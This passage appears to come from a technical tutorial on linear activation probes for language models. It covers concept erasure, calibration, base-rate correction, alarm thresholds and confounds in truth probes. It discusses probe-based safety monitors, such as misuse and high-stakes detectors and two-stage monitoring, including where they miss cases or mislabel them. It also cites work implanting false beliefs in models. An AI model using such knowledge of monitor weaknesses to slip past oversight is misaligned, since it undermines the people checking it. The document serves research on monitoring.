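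Removal works out similarly. Here are three ways of trying to remove c from the activation (c + n, n).

| What one subtracts | Remaining activation | Can a linear probe still find c? |
|---|---|---|
| The component along the filter (1, −1) | (n + c/2, n + c/2) | Yes |
| The component along the pattern (1, 0) | (0, n) | No |
| The filter's score times the pattern | (n, n) | No |

The amount of the concept that survives in the top row depends on the noise. If n has a standard deviation of 0.25, a new probe would still be about 98% accurate. The bottom row is an example of LEACE, an erasure method that uses the filter to measure how much of the concept is present and the pattern to remove it. It leaves h₂ unchanged and keeps the noise in h₁, so it changes the activation less than the middle row does when n is large.

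Fel and colleagues show that this holds in general. When a single direction is removed, the concept becomes uncorrelated with the remaining activation if and only if the subtracted vector is proportional to the pattern. The classes then have the same mean, and a theorem that Marks and Tegmark quote from the work on LEACE shows that in this case no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under cross-entropy or any other convex loss. A nonlinear probe may still succeed, as it would on the earlier toy layer with values −1, 0 and 1, where both classes have a mean of 0.

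Fel and colleagues also tested the choice on Waterbirds, using a version in which the background matched the bird in every training image. They penalised the classifier for relying on the background direction. The difference of means worked better than the probes they tried, and the results improved steadily as they moved from the filter to the pattern. This is one image dataset, but the results agree with the algebra. For steering, a related use, Marks and Tegmark found that the difference of means usually changed a model's answers more than the logistic regression direction did.

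The distinction between filters and patterns also applies to sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations into separate features. The encoder computes how strongly a feature is present, so its weights are filters. The decoder writes the feature back into the activation, so its vectors are patterns. Fel and colleagues therefore recommend using the encoder's weights to detect a feature and the decoder's vector to specify or remove it.

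The difference of means is a good estimate of the pattern only if nothing else differs systematically between the two classes. If the true statements in a dataset are also longer, the difference of means includes the effect of length, and so does the converted weight vector. Fel and colleagues avoided this problem on Waterbirds by estimating the background direction from 64 birds, each pasted onto both a land and a water background, so that the bird cancelled out of the difference. For text, the closest equivalent is pairs of sentences that are identical except for the concept. Such pairs are easy to write for negation or a swapped city name, but much harder for something like deception.

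## What the probability means

The sigmoid turns any logit into a number between 0 and 1, but a probe's output is an accurate probability only if it matches how often the concept occurs among texts with that output. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition: a classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every p, a fraction p of the examples that receive the output p are positive. If a calibrated probe outputs 0.95 for 1,000 texts, about 950 of them have the concept.

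Calibration alone does not make a probe useful. On a balanced dataset, a probe with w = 0 and b = 0 outputs 0.5 for every text and is perfectly calibrated, but its output gives no information about which texts have the concept. A stricter standard requires the probe's output p to equal P(1 | h), the chance that a text with exactly this activation has the concept.

### When the log odds are linear

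Let π be the share of texts that have the concept. Bayes' rule gives

ln[P(1 | h) / P(0 | h)] = ln[P(h | 1) / P(h | 0)] + ln[π / (1 − π)]

The ratio P(h | 1) / P(h | 0) is how many times as common the activation h is in texts with the concept as in texts without it. The term containing π is the log odds of the concept before anyone looks at the activation.

If the activations in the two classes follow normal distributions with means μ₊ and μ₋ and the same covariance matrix Σ, the log odds are linear in h, with the weight vector w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) derived above. Writing out the constant gives the intercept:

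b = −½ w·(μ₊ + μ₋) + ln[π / (1 − π)]

The class frequencies affect only the intercept, through the term ln[π / (1 − π)], where π is the fraction of positive examples. When the classes are balanced, this term is 0 and the boundary passes through the midpoint between the two class means. As the concept becomes rarer, the boundary moves towards the positive examples but keeps the same orientation.

In a one-dimensional example, the negatives are normally distributed around −1 and the positives around 1, both with variance 1. Then w = 2 and b = ln[π / (1 − π)], where π is the fraction of texts that have the concept. With balanced classes, the activation h = 1.47 has a logit of 2.94 and a probability of 0.95. If only one text in a thousand has the concept, b is −6.9 and the same activation has a probability of 0.019. The boundary moves from 0 to 3.45, and fewer than 1% of the positives lie beyond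 it.

If the two classes are Gaussian with different covariances, the log-odds are not linear in the activation. For example, when the classes are balanced, the positives have mean 1 and variance 1, and the negatives have mean −1 and variance 4, the true probability of the positive class peaks at 0.80 near h = 1.67. It falls to 0.003 at h = 6, because almost all activations that extreme come from the negative class. A linear probe's output keeps rising with h, so high outputs are especially suspect for activations far from the training data.

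p is a true probability if the log odds are linear in h, if training has found nearly the right w and b, and if new texts come from the same mixture as the training texts. In practice, any of these conditions can fail.

### Four readings of an output of 0.95

People read an output of 0.95 in at least four ways.

| Reading | Justified? |
|---|---|
| The label is positive with a 95% chance | Yes, after a calibration check on similar texts with the same share of positives |
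| The text contains a lot of the concept | No, if the training labels are only yes or no |
| The model is 95% confident | No |
| The activation is far on the positive side of the boundary | Yes, relative to other outputs of the same probe |

The natural reading of a logistic regression probe's output is the probability of a positive label, since cross-entropy training aims at that probability. How much the label can be trusted depends on who assigned it. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label conversations as high-stakes or low-stakes. At best, a probe trained on those labels estimates the chance that GPT-4o would call a conversation high-stakes. They acknowledge this, and when they checked samples by hand, they found that people mostly agreed with the labels.

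Within one probe, a probability further from 0.5 means the activation is further from the decision boundary, because the signed distance is proportional to the logit. The scale depends on the length of the weight vector w, which differs between probes, so two probes that both output 0.95 may place an activation at very different distances from their boundaries.

Researchers can measure the model's own confidence separately and compare it with the probe's output. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, made this comparison for probes that predict whether a medical answer is correct. They asked the model whether each answer was correct and took the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". On the two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this score ranked statements about as well as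 the probe did. On two smaller models, the probe's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.05 higher. Two scores with the same AUROC can still disagree about individual statements.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained probes on a model's reasoning, cut off before the final answer, to predict whether its forecast would be correct. For GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, the probe improved on the model's stated confidence in both ranking and calibration, so it was not simply reproducing that confidence. The probe still estimates the chance that the forecast is right, which may differ from any confidence the model acts on.

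### Does the output measure how much of a concept is present?

People can easily misread p as an amount when they see a probe's output plotted word by word. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) plotted four concepts, including ambition, this way in *What are They Thinking?* and described them as "waxing and waning" in the model's activations.

The ambition probe was trained on pairs of short texts written by GPT-4o. In one pair, the positive text was about aiming for a million followers this year, and the negative text, with a similar sentence structure, was about needing the followers to see something. The labels recorded whether a text had ambition but not how much.

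The traces come from 50 generated stories of 32 sentences each. Ambition appeared only in the two sentences that link each story's three paragraphs. The probe took as input the layer 13 activation of Llama-3-8B at the end of every word. Averaged over the stories, its output rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell below 0.5 elsewhere.

This is decent evidence that the probe tracks whether the current sentence is ambitious, even late in a long text. It doesn't show that a higher output means more ambition, since an output of 0.9 could come from strong ambition or from mild ambition in unmistakable words. The smooth curves don't show this either, because averaging can create them. If the output jumps from 0 to 1 at the third word of a sentence in half the stories and at the tenth word in the other half, the average is 0.5 between those words, though no single story has an output of 0.5.

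The traces were noisier at the start of each sentence. Abdelwahab and colleagues attribute this partly to the meaning being less clear at that point and partly to how they aligned sentences of different lengths. The first explanation fits the label-probability reading, since an output near 0.5 is reasonable when either label is still possible.

The researchers chose layer 13 because it best separated the ambitious sentences from the rest in these same stories, so the curves show the method at its best. For investigation, democracy and envy, the best layers in the same model were 31, 7 and 10.

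Directly testing whether the probability reflects how much ambition a text has would require texts that people had rated for degree of ambition. The test would check whether the logit rises with those ratings among texts that all have some ambition. The logit is better for this than the probability because the sigmoid compresses large differences near 0 and 1.

### Correcting for rare concepts

Researchers usually train probes on balanced data, while the concepts they want to detect are often rare. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how a probability should change when the share of positives changes. In terms of odds, with a share π in training and π′ in use, the rule is

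new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

A probe output of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. If the probe was trained on balanced data but only one text in a thousand has the concept where it is used, those odds must be divided by 999. The corrected odds and the corrected probability are both about 0.019. Subtracting ln 999, or about 6.9, from the probe's bias b makes the same correction.

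| Output of a probe trained on balanced data | One in 10 is positive | One in 100 is positive | One in 1,000 is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.019 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Even the best possible classifier needs this correction. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that the optimal rule for two normally distributed classes is calibrated on the original mixture but miscalibrated when the class frequencies change. Weighting examples so that both classes count equally in the loss has the same effect as balancing the data, so probes trained that way need the correction too.

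Elkan's proof assumes that the original probability was right and that the positives and negatives each look the same as before, with only their proportions changed. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that the correction leaves an error in the log odds unchanged but can increase or reduce the error in probability. For example, suppose a probe outputs 0.95 when the true figure is 0.99. After correction for a positive rate of one in a thousand, the output is 0.019 and the true figure is 0.090, almost five times as high.

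The rarity of a concept also affects how often a probe's flags are correct. Suppose a probe flags 90% of positives and 1% of negatives. If 1,000 of a million texts are positive, it flags 900 of them, along with 9,990 of the 999,000 negatives. Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged texts are positive, or about 8%. For half of the flagged texts to be positive, the probe could flag only about 0.09% of negatives.

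The 8% is higher than the 0.019 above because it applies to all texts that trigger an alarm, while the 0.019 applies only to texts with an output of exactly 0.95. For a probe calibrated on balanced data, that output is 19 times as common among positives as among negatives, while an alarm from the probe in this example is 90 times as common. Calculating the 8% requires only the two error rates and the share of positives, not calibrated probabilities.

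### Choosing a threshold

A threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest errors when the probabilities are correct, but some errors cost more than others. If correct decisions cost nothing, Elkan's rule is to flag a text when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01, and a text with a corrected probability of 0.019 is worth flagging even though it is probably harmless. Elkan gives the similar example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

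This rule requires accurate probabilities. Naive Bayes often ranks examples well, but its probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1, so Elkan advises finding its threshold empirically. The same advice suits many probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that detect misuse of Google's Gemini models. When a probe's score is above a threshold, the system can step in instead of continuing its reply. The error measure used to compare the probes gives the most weight to false alarms.

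*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) calculates that one needs 59 independent negative examples to certify, with 95% confidence, that an empirical threshold flags at most 5% of negatives. A threshold set at the highest score among n negatives is too low only if all n fall among the lowest-scoring 95% of all negatives, which has a probability of 0.95ⁿ. At n = 59 that is just under 0.05. Similarly, a limit of 1% takes 299 negatives and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. The negatives must be independent, so 59 messages from one conversation would not be enough. The calculation does not estimate how many positives the threshold catches.

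### Why probes tend to be overconfident

When the training data is separable, the probe's weights keep growing during training, which pushes nearly every output close to 0 or 1. The probe makes no errors on that data, so the data can't show how often it will be wrong on new texts.

More data reduces overconfidence without necessarily removing it. Bai and colleagues studied unpenalized logistic regression under ideal conditions, where inputs are normally distributed and labels follow a logistic rule. They proved that when the number of examples n and the number of dimensions d are both large, the classifier is overconfident at every output above 0.5, even if n is many times d. The gap between output and true frequency shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. In their simulation with 2,000 examples and 100 dimensions, overconfidence was visible at all confidence levels.

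The fitted weight vector tends to be too long, and it points partly in the wrong direction. Suppose the true weight vector has length 2 and the fitted one has length 3, at an angle of 30° to it. Bai and colleagues' formula then implies that about 81% of the texts with an output of 0.95 are positive. If the fitted vector had the correct length but the same 30° error, the figure would be about 90%.

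A ridge penalty usually improves calibration because it shortens w, provided that it does not also turn w much further from the true direction. Bai and colleagues note that the best penalty for accuracy may differ from the best for calibration. A penalty that is too strong makes the probe underconfident, with all its outputs close to 0.5.

Rescaling the outputs fixes only the average, which is why *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) calls calibration "a very partial fix". In the 30° example, relabeling every 0.95 as 0.81 would be right on average. But the true probabilities of those texts would still vary, typically between about 0.67 and 0.94, because the probe's score misses part of the true direction.

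### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Most repairs leave w alone and adjust the scores afterwards, using labelled examples that the probe did not train on. Platt scaling fits a tiny logistic regression whose only input is the probe's logit z:

new p = σ(Az + B)

With slope A = 0.4 and offset B = −0.2, a logit of 6 becomes 0.4 × 6 − 0.2 = 2.2, and the probability drops from 0.998 to 0.90. A slope below 1 corrects overconfidence, and the offset corrects scores that are all too high or too low. The base-rate correction is the case A = 1 with a known B.

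Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. Suppose five held-out texts, ordered from lowest to highest score, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third labels are in the wrong order, so the method pools them, and the new probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but it needs much more data. In this example, it assigns a probability of 1 based on only two texts.

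Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression can improve a poor ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and Platt scaling with a positive A preserves that order. Isotonic regression can create ties, as in the example, which may change the AUROC slightly. A probe can therefore have good AUROC and poorly calibrated probabilities. For example, multiplying every logit of a well-calibrated probe by 10 ruins its calibration without changing the order of the texts.

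The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. The outputs are sorted into bins, typically ten of equal width. The error is the average gap between the mean output and the share of positives in each bin, weighted by the number of examples per bin. If every output is 0.9 and 70% of the texts are positive, the error is 0.2.

### The medical statements

Mishra and colleagues measured the calibration of probes on four open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They took 500 American medical licensing questions from MedQA and paired each with a right and a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's shorthand note, and colloquial internet style. They trained the probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions, or 800 statements. The activations had between 2,304 and 4,096 dimensions,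 so a hyperplane could separate the training statements almost regardless of their labels.

This table gives the calibration error by register, averaged over the four models. It also gives the best cut-off for one of those models, chosen to maximise the share of positives caught minus the share of negatives flagged.

| Register | Raw error | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression | Best cut-off, Llama-3-8B |
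|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.64 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 | 0.97 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 | 1.00 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 | 0.04 |
| Mean | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 | |

A raw error of 0.341 means that the outputs were typically off by about a third of the scale. On one question about p-values, for example, the probe gave the wrong answer an output of 1.000 and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less extreme but still rank the wrong answer higher.

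Mishra and colleagues conclude that calibration is necessary but insufficient, since only one of the 16 combinations of model and register reached the conventional target error of 0.05 after Platt scaling. The raw errors are too large to be chance, but the test used only about 100 statements per combination, too few to judge the errors that remained after scaling. With 100 outputs spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe would show an error of about 0.10, because each bin holds only ten statements. The error of 0.086 for textbook prose could therefore reflect quite good calibration.

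They suggest that isotonic regression did worse because it overfitted the small sample. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the method nearly matched Platt scaling on textbook prose and fell far behind on the other registers.

The cut-offs of 0.04 and 1.00 show how far the scale can shift when only the writing style changes. Someone who set the threshold at 0.97 for patients' language would miss many correct colloquial statements. The exact figures are less reliable, because Mishra and colleagues chose each cut-off on the same 200 statements they used to score it. They also picked the best layer separately for each register, so different rows may come from different probes. The change in style affected the ranking less than the scale, but AUROC still fell from an average of 0.775 on textbook prose to about 0.10 below that on the other registers.

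Linear probes can be much better calibrated than this. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's verdict on other models' answers was correct, and reports calibration errors between 0.018 and 0.075. One reason for the low errors may be that it used linear regression, whose squared-error loss does not push outputs towards ever more extreme values on separable data.

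*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) illustrates why calibration error should not be the only measure. It also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between output and label, which rewards a probe for separating the classes as well as for calibration. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. The linear probe had the best Brier score of all the methods, 0.198 before Platt scaling, but after scaling its calibration error was 0.072, worse than the 0.039 of a small neural network.

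Logistic regression may also be better calibrated when there is little training data. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several kinds of probe, each trained on 600 examples per subject area. Averaged over five open-weight models, logistic regression was the best calibrated at predicting whether an answer was correct, and small neural networks had substantially higher calibration error in every area.

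### The high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues tested probes much further from their training data. They wanted to detect conversations where the model's output could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training texts in four languages and varied tones, lengths and styles. The probes read layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers. The six test sets included doctors' notes, conversations about mental health, and attempts to provoke a model into harmful replies. GPT-4o also labelled these, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous cases and balanced each set.

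Across the six sets, the best design from development averaged an AUROC of 0.916. Most of the calibration curves, which plot the output against GPT-4o's ratings, lay above the diagonal, so the probes consistently underestimated the stakes. This differs from the overconfidence in Bai and colleagues' theory, in which outputs are too extreme at both ends. A consistent underestimate looks like a wrong intercept, which the offset B in Platt scaling could correct if the error were the same everywhere. But calibration varied between test sets. It was particularly poor on the mental health texts, where the ranking was also weak, and on a set of medical dialogues with only 86 test examples.

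These curves show performance on test sets that are half positive and contain no borderline cases. Deployment data would include borderline conversations and, presumably, a much smaller share of high-stakes ones, so the probe's outputs would also need a base-rate correction.

In McKenzie and colleagues' two-stage system, a larger language model rechecks the texts the probe is least certain about. Because the probes were imperfectly calibrated, the researchers treated scores nearest the median, rather than 0.5, as the most uncertain. This is sensible when half the texts are positive. If one in a thousand were positive, the median text would be a typical negative, and rechecking it would waste effort. McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend this rule for a deployed system.

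The best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations when it flagged 1% of low-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, about 4% of the conversations the probe flagged would be high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues therefore propose using probes as a first filter that takes little compute, with a false alarm rate of perhaps 20 to 40%, followed by a check that takes more.

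### From token scores to a text score

A text has one activation per token, so producing a single output for the whole text requires combining them. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of doing this, and the choice of method changes what the output means.

Suppose a text has 100 tokens. Five consecutive tokens in the middle have a logit of 4, and all the others have a logit of −3. The same w and b then give very different results:

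| Rule | How it combines the logits | Combined logit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | Uses only the final logit | −3 | 0.05 |
| Mean | Averages all logits | −2.65 | 0.07 |
| Softmax, temperature 5 | Averages with more weight on high logits | −1.77 | 0.15 |
| Maximum of rolling means, window of 10 | Takes the highest average over 10 neighbouring tokens | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Maximum | Takes the highest logit | 4 | 0.98 |

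The sixth rule, attention, learns a second weight vector that determines how much each token counts. In practice, researchers train each probe with its own rule, so the weights adapt to that rule and the differences are usually smaller than they are here.

The mean measures how the text reads overall, so a brief passage counts for little in a long text. For a linear probe, averaging the activations gives the same result as averaging the logits. When Abdelwahab and colleagues replaced the activation at each word of their stories with the running average of all activations up to that point, the rise and fall of ambition disappeared. If 200 words have a logit of −1 and the next 20 have a logit of 3, the running average reaches only −0.64, and the probe's output rises from 0.27 to 0.35, still below 0.5.

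The maximum token score shows whether any single token looks positive, so false alarms become more likely as texts get longer. If each token of a harmless text has a one in a thousand chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a text of 100 tokens has a 10% chance of a false alarm, and a text of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance. Neighbouring tokens are related, so the true rates would be lower, but they would still rise with length. Rolling means reduce this effect by averaging out isolated spikes, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* selects a probe that combines rolling means with attention.

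On the high-stakes conversations, attention, softmax and the mean worked best, and the last token consistently did poorly. McKenzie and colleagues think this is because the stakes often depend on the context of the whole conversation. The two maximum rules did almost as well as the best rules on the medical dialogues, where a few specific words may be decisive. Whichever rule researchers use, they have to calibrate the probe and set its threshold on whole texts of the lengths it will be used on, because the false alarm rate per token doesn't reliably predict the rate per text.

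## Which concept the probe has learned

A probe trained to separate two sets of texts will use whatever separates them. If every true statement in a dataset were about geography and every false one about chemistry, a probe that detected geography would score perfectly as a truth probe. A property that correlates with the concept in the training data, as geography does here, is a confound. High accuracy and good calibration on similar texts don't rule out a confound, because the confound predicts the labels of those texts too.

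Truth is hard to isolate because many other properties accompany it. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) lists properties that a supposed truth probe might have learned instead, such as being true and containing no negation, being true and commonly believed, or being true and easy to verify online. The probe might also have learned whether the text is probable, since language models learn to predict text and true sentences are often more probable than false ones.

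The choice of training statements makes the problem worse. Researchers need statements whose truth is beyond dispute and which probably appeared in the model's training data. That excludes claims such as "France is hexagonal" and leaves mostly textbook facts, which are also widely believed and rarely contain "not". Sometimes the labels even favour another concept over truth. One dataset that Levinstein and Herrmann used includes the claim that humans have five senses, which is not unambiguously true. If a dataset labels many such claims true, a probe for "commonly believed" will score higher than a probe for truth.

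### The failure on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether the probe had learned "contains no negation", the rival concept that is easiest to check. They recreated an experiment by Azaria and Mitchell (2023), which trained probes on simple statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects, leaving out one subject at a time for testing. The probes were small neural networks rather than logistic regression, and they used activations from three late layers of LLaMA 30B. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

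| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

A probe that ignored "not" would give a negated fact the same answer as the plain one and score about 18% on the negated facts, while a probe that tracked truth would stay near 82%. The probes scored 37 to 41%, which is below chance, so they were responding largely to the statement underneath the negation. The probes in the last column were trained on the plain versions of the test facts and on 550 negated statements about companies, and they still did little better than guessing.

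Logical consistency alone does not show that a probe has learned truth either. Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels so that its outputs for a statement and its negation are far apart and add up to 1. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At two of the three layers, the probe had learned which sentence contained the negation, with an average output above 0.96 for plain sentences and below 0.04 for negated ones. A better version of the method might avoid this mistake, but other properties pass the same test. For example, negating a simple, familiar statement also changes whether most people believe it.

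### Datasets in which truth and its rivals disagree

Marks and Tegmark responded with datasets designed to distinguish between the candidate concepts. Their statements follow fixed templates about cities and countries, Spanish words and their English meanings, or which of two numbers is larger. They added negated versions, and statements that join two claims with "and" or "or". They sampled countries for the false statements at the same frequencies as in the true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other.

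The negated datasets separate truth from probability. Truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text have a correlation of 0.85 for plain city statements and 0.95 for plain translations, but −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gives France a higher probability than any other country, which makes the statement false.

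Marks and Tegmark also built a control set of 10,000 texts that make no factual claims. Each ends in the token to which LLaMA-13B assigns either the highest or the hundredth-highest probability. Probes trained to tell these endings apart worked well on the translations, where the true statements are almost always the more probable ones. They did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. Probability therefore cannot explain why a probe succeeds on both kinds of dataset.

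Probes transferred better when they were trained on statements together with their opposites. Adding negated city statements to the original ones raised average accuracy on the other datasets, mainly by improving accuracy on the negated translations. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, although no other dataset resembles number comparisons. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on the two number sets classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, which vocabulary and topic can hardly explain.

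Marks and Tegmark suggest that a feature such as "close association" confounds a truth probe trained only on plain statements. Association correlates with truth in plain statements like "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in negated ones like "Paris is not in France". Suppose truth sets one coordinate to 1 or −1, and association sets another to s or −s. A true plain statement then has activation (1, s), and a true negated one has (1, −s). A probe trained on plain statements gets weights proportional to (1, s), so its score for a true negated statement is proportional to 1 − s².

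| Size of association, s | Cosine between the truth directions of plain and negated statements | Plain-trained probe on negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.8 | Always wrong |
| 1 | 0 | Score of 0 for everything |
| 1/3 | 0.8 | Always right |

In LLaMA-2-13B, the directions that separate true from false statements about cities are opposite for plain and negated sentences in early layers, then perpendicular, and aligned in later layers. Alignment also differs with model size. True and false statements using "larger than" and "smaller than" separate along opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model, but along a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

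*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also found that the result depends on layer depth, using two directions described in *Truth is Universal* (2024). The general direction classifies truth whether or not a sentence contains a negation, while the reversing direction misclassifies negated sentences by swapping true and false. At layer 7 the reversing direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 0.1, but by the middle layers the general direction explained more. A truth probe trained on an early layer is therefore likely to be largely sensitive to negation.

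These results answer the objection about negation for larger models and suitable training data, but they do not show exactly what went wrong in the earlier experiment. Levinstein and Herrmann used an older model, later layers, a different token position, messier statements and a more flexible probe, any of which could have contributed.

### What the transfer experiments leave undecided

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". All their curated statements are simple and uncontroversial, so these properties coincide in every one. Adding more city statements will not help. Separating the properties would require statements that most people get wrong, that researchers can label with certainty, and that the model has the information to get right.

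*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a probe to separate false statements that people of a given era believed from false statements that they did not. This probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's, which suggests that "believed at the time" and "true" are different properties in the activations. The angle is weaker evidence than it looks, because probes with very different weight vectors can still give ordinary texts similar scores. According to the paper, its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood.

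A truth probe may also track what the model has learned rather than the facts when the two differ. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers implanted false facts in models through prompts or additional training and then applied truth probes. On multiple-choice answers, the probes largely favoured the implanted falsehoods. If a probe tracked truth in the world, retraining the model would not change how it classified a fact. The results were less clear for statements in chat format, because the probes already favoured many of the false statements in the original model.

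### Relying on a feature the probe does not need

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a maximum-margin probe can use other concepts even when the intended concept alone separates the classes perfectly. Logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin boundary on separable data when the penalty is weak.

A maximum-margin probe can use other features even when the concept and those features occupy separate coordinates and the concept's coordinates alone classify every training example correctly. Consider a classifier that uses only the concept. If the other features happen to separate the classes among the examples nearest to its boundary, the maximum-margin probe gives those features nonzero weight. Tilting the boundary slightly to use them moves the nearest examples further from it, and the remaining examples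 stay far enough away that the margin grows.

Four statements are enough to see it. Let the first coordinate be truth and the second association:

- The true statements are (1, 1) and (3, −1).
- The false statements are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1).

Suppose a probe reads two features, truth and association, and is trained on equal numbers of statements at four points. True statements lie at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and false ones at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). Truth alone separates the two classes with a margin of 1. Association has the same sign as the label for only half of the statements, so its correlation with the label is zero. But the weights (1, 1) give every statement a score of 2 in the correct direction, which is a margin of 2/√2, or about 1.41, the largest possible. The maximum-margin probe therefore weights association as heavily as truth. It gives a new true statement at (1, −2) a score of −1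 and misclassifies it as false.

With a strong ridge penalty, the direction would approach the difference of means, which is (4, 0) here. It ignores association only because association has the same mean in both classes. If association had matched the label in three quarters of the examples, the difference of means would include it too. The probe's use of association is also separate from the preference for high-variance directions described earlier, since both coordinates matter here even though truth varies more.

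Kumar and colleagues illustrate the result with a probe for gender in a model that predicts professions. If gender and profession correlate in the training texts, the gender probe will partly detect profession. Using that probe to remove gender from the activations will therefore also damage the information about profession.

### Paired examples and surface baselines

The most direct way to keep a probe from learning a confound is to remove the confound from the data. If two texts differ only in the concept, the parts they share cannot predict the label. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) goes further and writes each fact in four forms: true and false, each with and without a negation. Neither the subject nor the word "not" then predicts truth. Adding the difference of means for plain statements to the one for negated statements cancels association, which reverses under negation, and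 leaves truth. Subtracting one from the other cancels truth and leaves association. In the toy example, the two vectors are (2, 2s) and (2, −2s), and their sum is (4, 0).

Paired examples do not rule out properties that change with the concept in every pair. If the false text in each pair is also the less probable one, the probe can still learn probability instead of truth.

A surface baseline measures how well a label can be predicted without the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the usual version, which turns each text into a list of word counts, gives rare words more weight than common ones, and fits a logistic regression to these lists. This baseline differs from a logistic regression probe only in its input. The paper also tries baselines that use short character sequences or only the length of the text.

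The choice of baseline can greatly change how a result should be read. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe chose the right emotion out of ten for 63.6% of descriptions. That is about 54 points better than guessing, which would get 10%, but only nine points better than the word-count classifier, which got 54.6%. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found a larger advantage for sentiment, with an AUROC of 0.97 for the probe and 0.83 for word counts. Sentiment depends on how words combine, as in "not bad", and a word count mostly misses this.

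*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes the rule that a probe is evidence about the model's internals only to the extent that it beats the strongest classifier built on the text. The rule is sensible, but the probe's advantage is hard to measure. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the word-count classifier for toxicity had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled texts and 0.904 with about 5,000. A researcher who trains the baseline on too little data will overestimate how much the probe shows about the model.

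Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, studied this problem in benchmark contamination, where the question is whether a model was trained on a test's items. One recent method trains a linear probe to tell suspect items from items the model cannot have seen. In WikiMIA, a dataset widely used for this purpose, the two groups come from different periods and so differ in topic and vocabulary. Braun's surface classifier used averaged word embeddings, character sequences, simple counts such as length and share of digits, and text probabilities from an unrelated model. It reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.86 on WikiMIA without access to the model under test. On two parts of the Pile, a public training corpus, where the training and held-out texts are much better matched, it scored between 0.49 and 0.52.

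An earlier activation probe reached an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA. On models that researchers deliberately contaminated with randomly chosen test items, the same method scored 0.540 and 0.519. Most of its apparent ability to detect memorised text on WikiMIA probably came from the difference in dates between the benchmark's member and non-member texts.

Braun also found that subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's can produce false positives. In simulations without any contamination, this test gave false positives 3% of the time with 96 surface features and 99% of the time with 1,200. With more features and the same number of examples, the surface classifier learned its direction less well, and its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.57, which made the probe seem to have a large advantage.

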